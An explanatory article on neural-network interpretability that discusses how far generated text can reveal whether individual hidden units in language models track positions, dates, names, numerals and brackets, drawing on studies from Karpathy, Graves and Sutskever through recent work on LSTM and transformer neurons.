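# Reading generated text for what a language model's hidden units track: positions, dates, names and numbers

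## What is a hidden unit, and what would it mean for one to track a date?

A language model is a program that reads text and gives every symbol in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through layers of intermediate numbers. Each of those numbers is a hidden unit, and the network recomputes it at every step. Training adjusts the weights that connect the units until the predictions improve. Nobody chooses what each unit responds to, which is a by-product of this training.

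In generated text, lines often break at about the right width, brackets close, and a year appears where a biography would have one. A reader might guess that some unit tracks the position in the line, or that one switches on when a date is due. Researchers have found units of roughly this kind, but many plausible guesses have failed, sometimes because they treated several different claims about the network as one.

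### From scores to text

The network's last layer puts out one score, called a logit, for each symbol. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of symbol $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number which the person running the model chooses. A program generates a text, called a sample, by repeatedly drawing one symbol at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the network on the longer text.

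Suppose three symbols have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature $T = 1$, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The first symbol's probability rises to 87% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 51% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling always picks the most likely symbol (greedy decoding), and as $T$ becomes very large, all symbols become equally likely (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

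The sampling rule matters to anyone who reads samples to learn about the model. Aboulalaâ points out that drawing at $T = 1$ from the whole vocabulary is the only rule that reproduces the model's distribution exactly. It also produces messier text. If the implausible symbols have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a sample of 500 symbols will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later prediction depends on it. Chat systems therefore usually discard the improbable tail before drawing, which makes their output more orderly than text drawn from the model's full distribution.

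When the model generates text, the only randomness is in drawing each symbol. The network itself is deterministic, as Graves (2013) notes in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, so given a saved sample and the weights, one can feed the text back through the network and recover the value of every hidden unit at every symbol.

### Characters and tokens

In a character-level model, the symbols are single characters or bytes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained one such network on *War and Peace*, with a vocabulary of 87 characters. Today's large models mostly use tokens instead, which are words or fragments of words, and their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more.

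For dates the difference is awkward, because a year may not be a symbol at all. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, ran the string 10271606 (27 October 1606) through the tokenisers of several models:

| Pieces | Tokeniser |
|---|---|
| 10 / 27 / 1606 | rule-based ideal |
| 10 / 27 / 16 / 06 | OLMo |
| 1027 / 16 / 06 | GPT-3 |
| 102 / 716 / 06 | Llama 3, GPT-4o |
| 1 / 0 / 2 / 7 / 1 / 6 / 0 / 6 | Llama 2, Phi 3.5 |

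In Llama 3's version, one token holds the end of the day and the start of the year, so a unit that responded to "1606" there would have to combine information from that token and the next. Models can combine such pieces, and Bhatia and colleagues found that larger models do so in earlier layers. They also found that heavier splitting was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much weaker link between splitting and accuracy for English, German and Chinese than for languages with little training data.

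### Hidden units in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest kind the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ encodes the current symbol, $h_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous step, and the $W$s and $b$ are weights that training sets. The function tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A further matrix turns $h_t$ into the logits for the next symbol. Everything the network can use about earlier text has to pass through $h_{t-1}$, and this simple update rewrites all of it at every step.

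The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list of numbers, $c_t$, whose entries are the memory cells. Three gates control each cell:

$$i = \mathrm{sigm}(W_i[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_i) \qquad f = \mathrm{sigm}(W_f[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_f)$$

$$o = \mathrm{sigm}(W_o[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_o) \qquad g = \tanh(W_g[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

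The function sigm maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate $f$ multiplies the old memory, so a value near 1 keeps it and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $g$ enters the cell. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's content passes into $h_t$, where the rest of the network can use it.

A cell with $f$ near 1 and $i$ near 0 holds its value for as long as the gates stay that way. Karpathy and colleagues stress the plus sign in the update for $c_t$ because, during training, the correction signal passes back through an addition undiminished, so the network can learn to connect events that are far apart.

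### Neurons in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's chat models, have no memory cell that they overwrite from one symbol to the next. At each token position they keep a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions. Feed-forward blocks, also known as MLPs, work on each position alone, and a neuron is one hidden unit inside such a block. Simplifying the notation of Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, a block computes

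$$a_i = \phi(w_i \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)) \qquad x \leftarrow x + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, LN rescales it, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The input weights $w_i$ and the output vector $v_i$ stay fixed once training ends. Only the activation $a_i$ varies with the text, so all a neuron can do is add more or less of one and the same vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, conjectured that $w_i$ matches a pattern in the text and that $v_i$ stands for the tokens likely to follow it.

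*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for looking at neurons rather than single entries of the residual stream. The function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a meaningful coordinate. The entries of the residual stream aren't special in this way, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model.

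An LSTM cell can count characters by adding a small amount to its value at each step. A transformer neuron that tracks the same count has to recompute it at every token from what attention and the earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who finds "She was born in 1921" in a sample and concludes that the model tracks dates could mean any of three things.

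The weakest is output dependence, which means that the probabilities of the next symbol change with the property. The natural test is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property, such as "He was born in the year" and "He was born in the town". If a digit is much more likely after one than after the other, the output depends on whether a year should come next.

A property is readable if someone who can see the whole hidden state can recover it. The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the model's hidden units. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses.

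In single-unit coding, one unit carries the property by itself. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for this. In their example, a neuron for the word "blue" should have a large activation wherever the word occurs and an activation close to zero elsewhere. Raising the activation should also move the output towards blue things, and lowering it should move the output away from them.

A model's output can depend on a feature that no single hidden unit encodes. Consider a toy network with two hidden units that chooses, after the word "in", between "1" (the start of a year) and "P" (the start of "Paris"). $D$ is $+1$ where the context calls for a year and $-1$ where it calls for a place. $Q$ is $+1$ inside a quotation and $-1$ outside. The two units are $u_1 = D + Q$ and $u_2 = D - Q$. The logit of "1" is $u_1 + u_2 = 2D$, and the logit of "P" is always 0.

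| Context | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Chance of "1" | Chance of "1" with $u_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| year due, inside quotation | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| year due, outside | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| place due, inside quotation | 0 | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| place due, outside | −2 | 0 | 12% | 50% |

Samples from this model would look very good, with a year in most of the places where a year belongs. The output depends only on $D$, and a probe could read $D$ perfectly because the two units add up to $2D$. But $u_1 = 0$ occurs both when a year is due and when a place is due, and the same is true of $u_2$. Someone looking for a single year unit would find two units that each only partly track whether a year is due. Switching $u_1$ off makes a year and a place equally likely in two of the contexts and leaves the other two unchanged.

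Trained networks do the same on a larger scale. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, picks "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Few properties affect the output more plainly than whether the subject is singular or plural, yet controlling the choice of verb took on the order of a hundred neurons. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units. If that is right, properties spread over many neurons should be common.

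Information can also be readable from a hidden state without the model using it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 play both sides of research conversations between people at four levels of expertise. At layer 8 of 80, a probe could identify the conversation partner's level with 79% accuracy, against 25% by chance. They then inserted the difference between two levels into the hidden state and measured how much of it reached the last layer. About 1% got through when they inserted it at layer 8, compared with 86% at layer 36. The evidence comes from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, but the gap is very large.

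In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the opposite in image models that count objects. Swapping some parts of the middle layers flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts.

Whether a property appears to affect a model's output can depend on how the text is generated. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example with two options. The first always has logit 0, and the second has logit −2 or −1 depending on the property. The first option is always the top choice, so greedy text would show no dependence on the property. But the second option's probability changes from 12% to 27%, which a large enough batch of samples at $T = 1$ would reveal.

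### Position, dates, names and numerals

Each of these words covers several properties, and a unit might respond to one of them and not to the others.

Position can mean the distance from the last line break, from the start of the document, or from the bracket that opened the current span. It can also mean whether the text is inside brackets and how deeply nested it is. These quantities reset at different points in the text, so an experimenter can tell them apart.

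A unit that tracks dates might respond where a year is due, while the model is processing the digits of a year, or only when the year is 1921. For names of people and places, a unit might signal that a name is in progress, distinguish people from places, or respond to one particular person. The character-level network that Graves trained on Wikipedia produced "Lochroom River" and "Mughal Ralvaldens". These invented names show that the network learned what names look like, but they are little evidence of whether anything inside it represents a real river or person.

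The research literature uses "number" for both numerals and grammatical number, so a "number unit" could track either. A numeral is a string of digits, such as 1921, whether it stands for a year, a price or a count. Grammatical number is the difference between singular and plural, as in the "is" and "are" of the Llama experiment.

### A quotation cell written by hand

Quotation marks are a good example of what single-unit coding would look like. The words inside a quotation don't indicate when it will close, so Graves argues that a model that closes its quotations correctly must have some memory of having opened them. Karpathy and colleagues call it "a simple exercise" to write weights for a single cell that tracks whether a quotation is open, and they later found cells like this in trained networks.

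Take plain typewriter text, in which the same mark opens and closes. Let $q$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let $h_{t-1}$ be the cell's own output one character earlier. These weights will do:

$$i = \mathrm{sigm}(20q - 40h_{t-1} - 10) \qquad f = \mathrm{sigm}(10 - 20q)$$

$$g = \tanh(10q) \qquad o = \mathrm{sigm}(10)$$

The output gate is always open. On an ordinary character $f$ is almost 1 and $g$ is 0, so the cell keeps what it has. On a quotation mark $f$ drops to almost 0 and wipes the cell, and the input gate then decides whether to write a fresh 1. It does so only if the cell was off before, because the weight of −40 holds the gate shut whenever $h_{t-1}$ is high. Here is the cell reading `a "hi" b`, with values rounded:

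| Character | $h_{t-1}$ | $i$ | $f$ | $g$ | $c_t$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| space | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| h | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| i | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| " | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| space | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell's value decays slowly because $f$ is 0.99995, slightly below 1. After a thousand characters inside a quotation, the value is still 0.96, which is ample.

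The cell affects the text only if something uses its output. If the logit of the quotation mark includes the term $4h_t$, being inside a quotation multiplies the odds of a quotation mark coming next by about 21. If the weight is zero instead of 4 and no other unit uses the cell, the cell still tracks every quotation perfectly, but the samples are the same as they would be without it.

The cell responds to whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd, not to being inside a quotation. On most text the two agree. But when a speech runs over several paragraphs, many English novels put an opening mark at the start of each paragraph and a closing mark only at the end of the last. In a two-paragraph speech, the second opening mark switches the cell off, and the closing mark switches it back on just as the speech ends. The cell is then on during narration and off during dialogue until another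 unpaired mark corrects it.

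## What can generated text show on its own?

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained character-level recurrent networks with 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million parameters each, which was very large for the time. In these networks, the current character determined the weights that carried the hidden state forward, and there were no LSTM cells. The researchers trained separate networks on Wikipedia, the New York Times and a collection of machine-learning papers, then read the generated text.

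The samples make no sense, but they contain years and names in roughly the right places. The network trained on Wikipedia wrote "In 1996" and "the 15th century BE". The one trained on newspaper text put events in 1978 and 1946 and quoted a "Bernard J. Marco Jr. of Pennsylvania". Sutskever and colleagues report that many of the plausible names did not appear in the training text. They also report that the networks usually balanced parentheses, even over distances of about 30 characters.

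There is little printed evidence for this. The Wikipedia sample was chosen as the "most intriguing" of fewer than ten runs, which favours unusual output. The paper draws attention to parentheses near the end of that sample, but the printed version has none. The machine-learning sample has six bracketed spans, but five hold three characters or fewer, and a model could close those by memorising short strings. Only the sixth, "(two or more skewprecision)", is long enough to suggest that the network tracked the open bracket.

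### One bracket more or less

A small experiment in the same paper is more informative. The machine-learning network received two prompts that differed in one character, and the paper prints two continuations of each:

| Prompt | How the continuations begin |
|---|---|
| (ABC et al | ., 2003) and ., 2002) |
| ABC et al | . (2003b) and . (2008) |

Given "(ABC et al", the network added a comma and the year, then closed the bracket. Without the opening bracket, it put the year in its own brackets. Both are correct citation styles, and the string "(ABC et al" never occurred in the training text.

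Models that rely on exact matches can't do this. An n-gram model predicts the next character by counting what followed the same few characters in training. After "(ABC et al.", the choice is between a comma and a space. To use the opening bracket, eleven characters back, the model would need counts for strings that begin with "(ABC et al.". It has none, so it falls back on a shorter ending that it has seen, perhaps " et al.". Both prompts share that ending, so the model makes the same prediction for both. Sutskever and colleagues tested two stronger systems of their day, a statistical model called the sequence memoizer and the compression program PAQ, and the bracket didn't affect the predictions of either.

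Four continuations would be weak evidence by themselves, because randomly assigning two to each prompt would sort them perfectly by citation style one time in three. With four continuations per prompt, that would happen less than 3% of the time. The paper calls the effect "extremely robust" but gives no count.

Even a robust effect doesn't show what the network responds to. The network could be tracking whether a bracket is open, or it could have learned to write a comma later after a bracket directly before a capitalised name. The prompt "(1) ABC et al" would help to distinguish these explanations because its bracket has already closed. So would "(see the survey by ABC et al", where the bracket is open but far from the name.

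A minimal pair also needs a control, because almost any edit changes what a model writes. Many chat models receive the current date in a hidden system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date, using greedy decoding and questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Across six models and four benchmarks, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 flipped a median of 6.6% of items between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of prompts processed together did.

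Changing the date changes a model's output, but models seem to react to the changed characters regardless of what they mean, so this effect is little help to someone looking for a unit that tracks the date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied the date across all of 2024 for nine models and found no date that was consistently better. A given date shifted the accuracy of two models in the same direction 51% of the time, which is what chance would give. In Llama 3.1 8B, rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date did.

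The bracket experiment is better than this because the continuations changed in a specific way that you would expect from English citation style. A good control would replace the bracket with another mark, such as an asterisk, and check that the citation style does not change.

### Closed tags and leftover missiles

The network in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* was larger, with seven layers of 700 LSTM cells and about 21 million weights. Graves trained it on raw Wikipedia files, including the markup, and printed a four-page sample. In the sample, the network balances parentheses, quotation marks and the equals signs around headings. It also closes nested XML tags, the labels that mark where a page or title starts and ends, and indents them correctly.

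Graves argues that closing a quotation requires memory, and the same argument applies to brackets. It holds for a recurrent network whenever the text between the opening and closing marks gives no clue about the closing one. If two texts differ only in an early bracket and the network's predictions still differ twenty characters later, its hidden state must have differed at every step in between.

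But the text in between often gives a clue. In "(ABC et al., 2003", the comma shows that a bracket is open, since the other citation style has no comma there. The network has to keep track of the bracket only until it writes the comma, and after that it can use the comma instead. The nested tags are weaker evidence than they seem for a similar reason. In Wikipedia's files, the tags that end an article come in a fixed order, so the previous line is usually enough to predict the next closing tag. The best test is a long span of ordinary prose inside a bracket or quotation.

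The sample also contains many missile-related terms. Graves didn't shuffle the training text, and the last complete article before training ended was about intercontinental ballistic missiles. Training had just adjusted the weights to that article, which affected everything the network generated afterwards. Someone who saw only the sample might have looked for a hidden unit that tracks a military topic. A word's frequency in samples depends on both the model's general tendencies and its response to the text so far, and only a comparison between contexts can separate the two.

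### Counting dates and phone numbers

A model that copies a passage from its training text also copies the passage's closed brackets and valid dates. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) therefore systematically compared generated text with the training text. They found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer, sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words.

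They gave GPT-2 the openings of real web pages, let it continue, and collected every word it wrote that wasn't in its 7.7 billion words of training text. One of the researchers sorted these words by hand. A "word" is anything between two spaces, so 11-28-1998 is one word and "June 28, 2021" is three.

| Type of novel word | Count | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary numbers | 672 | generally well formed, but one starts with 0 (0,936,000) |
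| dates | 49 | none is impossible |
| phone numbers in digits | 190 | mostly in North American formats |
| phone numbers partly in letters | 4 | the letters match the digits in none of them |
| names, including usernames | 1,499 | not checked |

All 49 dates are possible, so GPT-2 evidently keeps months and days within their ranges. But 49 dates are too few to show whether it has learned that November has 30 days. Suppose a program picks a month from 1 to 12 and a day from 1 to 31 independently at random. Of the 372 combinations, 366 are real dates, counting 29 February, so all 49 dates would be possible about 45% of the time.

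The lettered phone numbers are a harder test, because the digits have to agree with letters that GPT-2 has just written. There are only four cases, but other numbers fail in the same way. GPT-2 converted 1,240 pounds to 735 kilograms (the right figure is about 562) and described a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml. It also wrote "752th". GPT-2 gets the form of a number right much more reliably than its relation to other numbers nearby. These samples fit the hypothesis that some unit signals "a number is due here" much better than the hypothesis that a unit carries the quantity itself.

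### Names, numbers and brackets in newer models

GPT-2 invented many different names, whereas recent chat models tend to reuse a few. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* from four models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with prompts such as "Write a story". "Elias" appears in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary English novels.

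Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a first name. Across 20 models, this chance averaged 7.3% when no steps were taken against repetition. It would be about the same for a model that used only 14 names, all equally often.

These counts aren't directly comparable with those in the GPT-2 study, which covered only words absent from the training text. They do show that a frequent name is weak evidence of what a model tracks. An Elias in every fourth story is a strong preference, probably left by later training, much like the missiles. To find out whether the model tracks when a name is due, one would have to compare places in a story where a name fits with places where it doesn't.

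Models also favour some digits and numbers over others. Small digits are more common than large ones in ordinary text, and *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that when the open model Mistral 7B got a number wrong, the first wrong digit was skewed even more towards small digits. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a chat model chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

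Brackets allow a stricter test because there is a right answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on short lines of Python that needed one to four closing brackets. The tokenisers had a single token for each of these four endings, so a model had to produce all the brackets in one step. All seven models always got one and two brackets right. Most did badly on three and four, and no version of GPT-2 ever got four right.

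Errors can be more informative than successes. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) reports that when Code Llama failed to close three brackets, the prompt always contained nine to eleven opening ones. The prompts that needed four closing brackets contained at most eight opening ones. This suggests that the model had trouble with the number of opening brackets, which correct outputs alone would not have shown.

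### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a year follows one prompt in 2% of samples and another in 4%. A reader with ten samples of each would probably miss this doubling, because ten samples would contain no year 82% of the time for the first prompt and 66% of the time for the second.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of samples needed for each prompt:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.058}{0.0004} \approx 1140$$

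The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences require many samples. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 samples per prompt.

None of this is necessary if one has access to the model's probabilities. In a character-level model, one can run each of the two prompts through the network once and add up the probabilities of the ten digits, which gives the exact probability that the next character is a digit.

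It takes more care when the answer can span several tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer from 1 to $N$ and computed the probability of every possible answer:

$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here $v$ runs over two ways of writing the number $n$, with and without a space in front, and $P(v \mid \text{prompt})$ is the product of the probabilities of $v$'s tokens. The second factor is the probability that the model stops there. Without it, the figure for 1 could include cases where the model goes on to write 17. The sum slightly understates the total because it leaves out unusual spellings, such as a "1" token followed by a "7" token where 17 has a token of its own.

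As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 samples from a small Qwen model. The most common valid answer, 15, had a computed share of 57.9% and a sampled share of 58.7%. Ansari then used the method to measure how much instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a chat model, had changed the probabilities. With $N = 30$, the untuned Gemma 3 4B gave 17 roughly the one-in-thirty chance it would have in a uniform choice, while the tuned version gave it more than 99.9%. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had already found, from 1,500 answers per model, that untuned models were closer to uniform.

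The exact method is most useful for rare events. For ranges of 10 or more, the typical tuned model returned the number 1 less than a ten-thousandth as often as an average number from the middle of the range. A hundred samples could not show this, because even a fair generator over 1 to 100 would produce no 1s in 37% of such batches.

Experiments on dates can also use probabilities instead of samples. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put different years into the phrase "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year at which the past tense was less likely than the present or future forms as the model's implied current year. Across 13 untuned models, this was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. This dependence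 on dates is much more meaningful than the flipped benchmark answers, because the output changes in the direction that the year's meaning predicts.

Sampling is still useful for estimating the probability that a year appears somewhere in the next three sentences, because far too many possible continuations contain one to add up all their probabilities. It is also needed for commercial models that return only text. Both sampling and calculating exact probabilities require many different prompts, because even an exact result for one pair of prompts may not hold for others.

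### From the text to the hidden units

Generated text can establish output dependence if the prompts are controlled and the differences are too large or too consistent to be due to chance. It can sometimes also establish the second claim, that a property is recoverable from the hidden state. The model computes its probabilities from its final hidden state, so any property that can be reliably recovered from the probabilities can also be recovered from that state. In a transformer, the property may not be recoverable from the states at earlier positions, because the model can use attention to retrieve an opening bracket when it needs to close it. In any network, a property can be recoverable from the hidden state but not from the probabilities, as the handwritten quotation cell with an output weight of zero shows.

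Generated text can't show whether a single hidden unit tracks a given feature. The toy network with two mixed units produced years in the right places without a year unit, and trained models behave in much the same way. In tests by Rai and colleagues, Code Llama closed brackets correctly 96% of the time. Of its 131,072 neurons, 852 favoured the right ending at least 70% of the time for exactly one of the four bracket counts, six did so for two counts, and none did for three or four. One attention head did handle all four, but no one could have identified it from the generated code.

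Similar outputs can come from different mechanisms. After instruction tuning, the models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied gave nearly the same current year whether the researchers inferred it from verb tense or asked for it directly. In one model, they could change the year implied by verb tense by altering a single direction in the residual stream, a fixed combination of many hidden units. They found no consistent pathway for the direct question. When they stated a different year in the prompt, the directly reported year followed it in 94.6% of cases, while the year implied by verb tense did so in 1.7%.

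## How does a pattern in the text become a hypothesis about one unit?

To connect a property to a particular unit, researchers record the units' activations while the model processes text. One small study started with odd words in a sample, traced them to a unit, labeled what that unit tracks, and ran some tests of the label. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a character-level LSTM with one layer of 256 units on the first 7 million characters of English Wikipedia, holding back a tenth for development. The model treats a space like any other character, so it has no built-in list of words.

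### "Breaked" and "indicatement"

About one in twenty tokens in the model's samples was a nonce word, found in neither the training text nor an English dictionary. Some look like noise, such as "knwotator" and "ouctromor". But "breaked" adds the regular past ending to a verb, and "indicatement" adds -ment to a verb, as "agreement" does. English uses "broke" and "indication" instead, but the model added each ending to the right kind of word. "Therapie" and "applie" look like "therapies" and "applies" with the -s removed but the -ie not changed back to -y. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez took these words as a sign that the model can identify morphemes, the meaningful parts of words.

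The researchers tested part of this guess on the model's output. Each English suffix tends to attach to a particular part of speech, such as -ment to verbs, -hood to nouns and -ness to adjectives. The researchers sampled invented stems such as "restruct", "cosmony" and "nucleent", which the model could not have memorised with any suffix. They sorted the stems into verbs, nouns and adjectives and computed the average probability of 19 suffixes after each group. Eleven suffixes were most probable after the kind of stem they normally attach to, and -ment was more than twice as probable after verbs as after nouns or adjectives.

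The paper describes eleven out of nineteen as "almost 70%", but it is 58%. If each suffix favoured one of the three groups at random, eleven or more would be right about 2.4% of the time, so the effect is probably real. However, the program that sorted the stems read the same hidden state that produces the suffix probabilities, so the two measurements aren't independent.

### From an observation to a named unit

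Getting from a regularity in the output to a claim about one unit takes roughly seven steps:

1. Observe a regularity in generated text, such as endings in sensible places.
2. Guess a property that the model might track in order to produce it, such as where a word part ends.
3. Run real text through the model and save the activation of every unit at every character.
4. For each unit, rank the contexts by activation, or print whole passages with each character coloured by activation.
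5. Name the unit after what its strongest contexts have in common.
6. List other descriptions that fit the same contexts.
7. Test the descriptions on new text about which they disagree.

For the ranking step, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used the "top K contexts" method from *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016). Kádár and colleagues adapted it from computer vision, where researchers collect the images that activate a unit most strongly. The method records the activation of unit $i$ at step $t$ in a table as $M_{it}$, then sorts each row to find the $K$ places in the text where that unit is most active.

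Kádár and colleagues applied this to a network that read photo captions word by word. One part predicted the next word, and another predicted the photo. A unit in the word-predicting part had "other cars driving", "watches cars racing" and "with passengers driving" among its top contexts, which suggests it responds to travel by road.

Another unit in that part shows why the sixth step is necessary. Its printed contexts are "woman holding two", "playing with two", "group of three" and "several other hot". Kádár and colleagues list it under number modifiers because a statistical model had found it useful for recognising them. But "several other hot" doesn't end in a numeral. In all four contexts a plural noun is probably about to follow (hot dogs, perhaps), so the unit could be tracking grammatical number instead. To check, one could compare "woman holding one", which has a numeral but takes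 a singular noun, with "woman holding many", which has no numeral but takes a plural.

The journal version of the work, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, drops the section on top contexts and scores units by mutual information:

$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a,c} p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

Here $A$ is the unit's activation, sorted into bins that each hold 5% of the values, and $C$ is the kind of context, such as the last three words or their grammatical roles. The score is zero if activation and context are independent. It uses the unit's activations on the whole text, and the top contexts only illustrate units that score highly.

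Kementchedjhieva and Lopez kept five contexts per unit from about 6.3 million characters of training text. About 40 of the 256 units looked meaningful, but the paper doesn't estimate how many random sets of five contexts would also have looked meaningful. Karpathy and colleagues used coloured passages to display cells for line length and quotations, which also show where a unit is inactive.

The researchers also ranked contexts by the absolute value of the activation. An LSTM unit's output can be negative, so a list of five could mix contexts with strongly positive activations and contexts with strongly negative ones. The same problem affects recent transformers, in which a neuron's activation often depends on two numbers that can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions, so their browsing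 tool, GLUScope, shows separate examples for each combination.

A user can also start from a phrase instead of a unit. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a visual tool for this. The user selects a stretch of text and an activation threshold, and the tool picks out the units that stay above the threshold over that stretch. It then searches a large text for other passages with a similar pattern of activity and displays them next to labels such as parts of speech. If the matching passages don't share the expected property, the user revises or rejects the hypothesis. Someone interested in dates could select "in 1921" and check whether the matches contain other years. Because the tool can pick out several units, the user doesn't have to assume from the start that a single unit tracks the property.

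### A punctuation unit or a year unit?

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez named three of their units. One is the "punctuation unit", which they describe as seeming to respond to closing punctuation marks. These are its five top contexts, cut off at the character where the activation peaked:

- r (1936-1939)
- chool in 1921.
- il 13, 1813.
- ified in 1901.
- (1993-1998)

All five end in a closing mark that comes straight after a four-digit year. Suppose one in five closing marks on Wikipedia followed a year, which is surely too high. If the unit responded equally to all closing marks, its top five would all follow years only about once in 3,000 tries. The name "punctuation unit" is therefore probably incomplete.

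The name people give a unit depends partly on what they were looking for. The paper prints only one full sentence from the model's samples, and it contains "in 2012" and "in 1973". A reader who had started from those years instead of from "breaked" might have looked at the same five contexts and concluded that the unit tracks years.

At least four descriptions other than "closing punctuation" are possible. The unit might respond to the end of a year, to any punctuation mark after a digit, or only to a closing mark after a year. It might also respond to the end of a range of years. That would explain only two of the five contexts, but a unit may respond to more than one thing.

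Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did not test these alternatives. Five short texts would be enough to tell them apart. The table works out what each description predicts for the unit's activation at the last character:

| Text | Closing mark | End of a year | Mark after a digit | Closing mark after a year | End of a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the school in 1921. | high | high | high | high | low |
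| the school in Leeds. | high | low | low | low | low |
| the school owed $1921. | high | low | high | low | low |
| the school in 1921 (then a space) | low | high | low | low | low |
| the school in 1919-1921. | high | high | high | high | high |

No two columns are the same, so a clear result would rule out all but one of the five descriptions. The most useful pair is "in 1921." and "owed $1921.", because the last five characters are identical. A unit that responds differently to the two must depend on earlier text, which would be evidence that it tracks years rather than strings of digits.

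A real test would need many sentences of each type and would record the size and sign of the activation. Size matters because a unit could reach 0.95 on closing marks after years and 0.90 on all other closing marks. Its top five contexts would then all contain years, even though the label "punctuation unit" would still be nearly right.

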